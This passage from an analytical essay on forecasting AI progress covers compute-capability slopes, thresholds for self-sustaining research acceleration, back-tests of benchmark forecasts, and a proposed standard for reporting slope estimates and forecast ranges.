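The threshold can be recalculated using a rough conversion between the two scales. Ho and colleagues found that frontier growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year in April 2024, and Epoch AI found a rise from about 8 to 15 index points a year at the same date, so one unit is worth about 22 points. If research effort triples each year, as the paper assumes, the threshold is 24% using the recipe gain from the pooled regression (0.21 units a year), 17% using the gain from the Llama families, and 13% using the gain from the regression with a date term.

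A lower compute slope thus brings self-sustaining acceleration closer. The paper's estimate of 9% is below all three thresholds, but much closer to the last. An analyst who takes the slope from one study and the rate of algorithmic progress from another can easily miss this.

The paper calls the relationship between capability and compute close to log-linear over many orders of magnitude and treats its slope as constant. To check this and its other assumptions, it asks laboratories to publish:

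- the training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training compute
- algorithmic efficiency measured at several scales
- capability and compute figures over a wide enough range to reveal curvature
- research spending on staff, experiments and AI inference, and how each has grown
- experiments that measure how much a more capable model raises research productivity

It also suggests a cheap survey asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help show how strongly recipe gains depend on compute, which is the source of the difference between the 23% and 50% figures.

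Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers some of the same topics. It measures how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how the company allocates compute, and how well people oversee AI agents.

### Back-testing

A back-test fits a forecasting method to earlier models and checks its predictions against later ones. The analyst must exclude everything that a forecaster could not have known at the time, including later benchmark scores used to build a capability scale.

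In its 2023 study of benchmark predictability, Epoch AI held out the models with the most scaled compute and fitted S-shaped curves to the rest, using models in 36 sizes from 11 architectures. The curves' predictions of overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average. Errors grew over larger increases in compute, and predictions were poor when the curves were fitted only to weak models and scores later rose steeply. Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict than averages.

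The study also forecast that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast is stated in compute and gives no date, so checking it requires compute figures that leading developers no longer publish.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) held out models by release date instead, which is closer to a forecaster's task. They divided 38 models into four groups by date and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from scaled compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the main component of scores on several benchmarks or an Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers.

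The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Here a frontier model is one that no model with less compute, or with an earlier date, had beaten.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main benchmark component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

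Release date gave the two best results for frontier models. But when Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all models, compute did better, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for date. Date works well at the frontier because compute and training recipes both improve there over time. The full sample also includes small new models, which date alone doesn't separate from large ones. The frontier results rest on few models, so small differences between methods mean little.

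Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo to forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% with a simple setup and 87% with the best public tools. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the higher forecast and 27 above the lower one. The researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative because the lower forecast made no allowance for extra computation during the test. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, their two forecasts were 55% and 66%.

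A method can pass such a test and still be useless for predicting a slowdown. While compute stays on trend, slopes of 0.12 and 0.22 predict almost the same growth when each is paired with its own estimate of the recipe gain. Their predictions differ for models that depart from the trend. If a model has ten times the usual compute for its date, a slope of 0.12 predicts an extra 0.28 units, and a slope of 0.22 predicts an extra 0.51. The test should therefore hold out models that depart from the trend.

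GPT-4.5 does little to show which slope forecasts better, because both predict nearly the same increase. It came out two years after GPT-4, probably with about ten times the training compute. (The LifeArchitect.ai estimate in the MIT data implies about 200 times, which is implausibly high.) The pooled slope and its recipe gain predict an increase of 0.9 units, and the slope and recipe gain from the regression with a date term predict 1.0. The actual increase was 0.49. Halving the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 would lower the predictions by only 0.15 and 0.08 units, respectively, so an error of that size can't explain the whole shortfall. Much of the rest is probably because GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, while the recipe gains come partly from models that are.

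### Slopes fitted before reasoning models

Progress has been faster since 2024, which makes older slopes misleading in a predictable way. If compute growth stayed at 1.50 log units a year, the rise in capability growth from 0.35 to 0.69 units would double an uncontrolled frontier slope from 0.23 to 0.46, even if the return to compute had not changed. With a fixed-recipe slope of 0.168, halving compute growth would have reduced capability growth by 36% before April 2024 but by only 18% afterwards, assuming the slowdown did not affect recipes.

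A single linear date term averages the two periods, so it underestimates how quickly recipes improved for the newer models. An analyst with enough data can let the trend change in 2024 and use the later rate in the forecast. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI and Anthropic accelerated at different times, a single break for the whole industry will still fit individual developers poorly.

The size of the change also depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, while the rate of progress on Epoch's own index nearly doubled. Epoch also cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

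Refitting on recent data doesn't solve every problem. According to the self-improvement paper, scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished and compute figures since 2024 are scarce. There is therefore little public evidence on whether compute used for reinforcement learning improves performance as much as the same amount used for pretraining.

### A reporting standard

An analyst can make these choices visible by reporting every estimate in the same way.

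1. **Scale and logs.** State the outcome, the base of each logarithm and the unit of the slope. "0.168 capability units per natural-log unit of compute" is complete, while "a slope of 0.168" is not.

2. **Sample rule.** Write down which models qualify before fitting anything. Say whether "frontier" means compute, score or a record at release, and how the rule treats reasoning models, distilled models and missing compute figures. Even unreleased models can matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's internal models raised its estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

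3. **Table of slopes.** Give the slope for the full and frontier samples, with and without a date control and developer constants. Include the number of models and a standard error for each. METR's assessment shows why one interval isn't enough. Its main interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but using models from all developers gave 1.4, and other analysis choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

4. **Leave-one-out range.** Refit without each influential model, then without each developer or family. The three Llama slopes average 0.168, but dropping one family at a time gives averages from 0.15 to 0.19.

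5. **Forecast range.** Run the forecast with every slope in the table, pairing each with the recipe gain from the same regression. Then repeat it with recipe gains that slow in proportion to compute. For the slowdown above, slopes from 0.12 to 0.22 give a fall in capability growth of 16% to 30% if recipes are unaffected, and the second assumption extends the range to 50%. If the forecast has a central estimate, say which slope and which assumption about recipes produced it.
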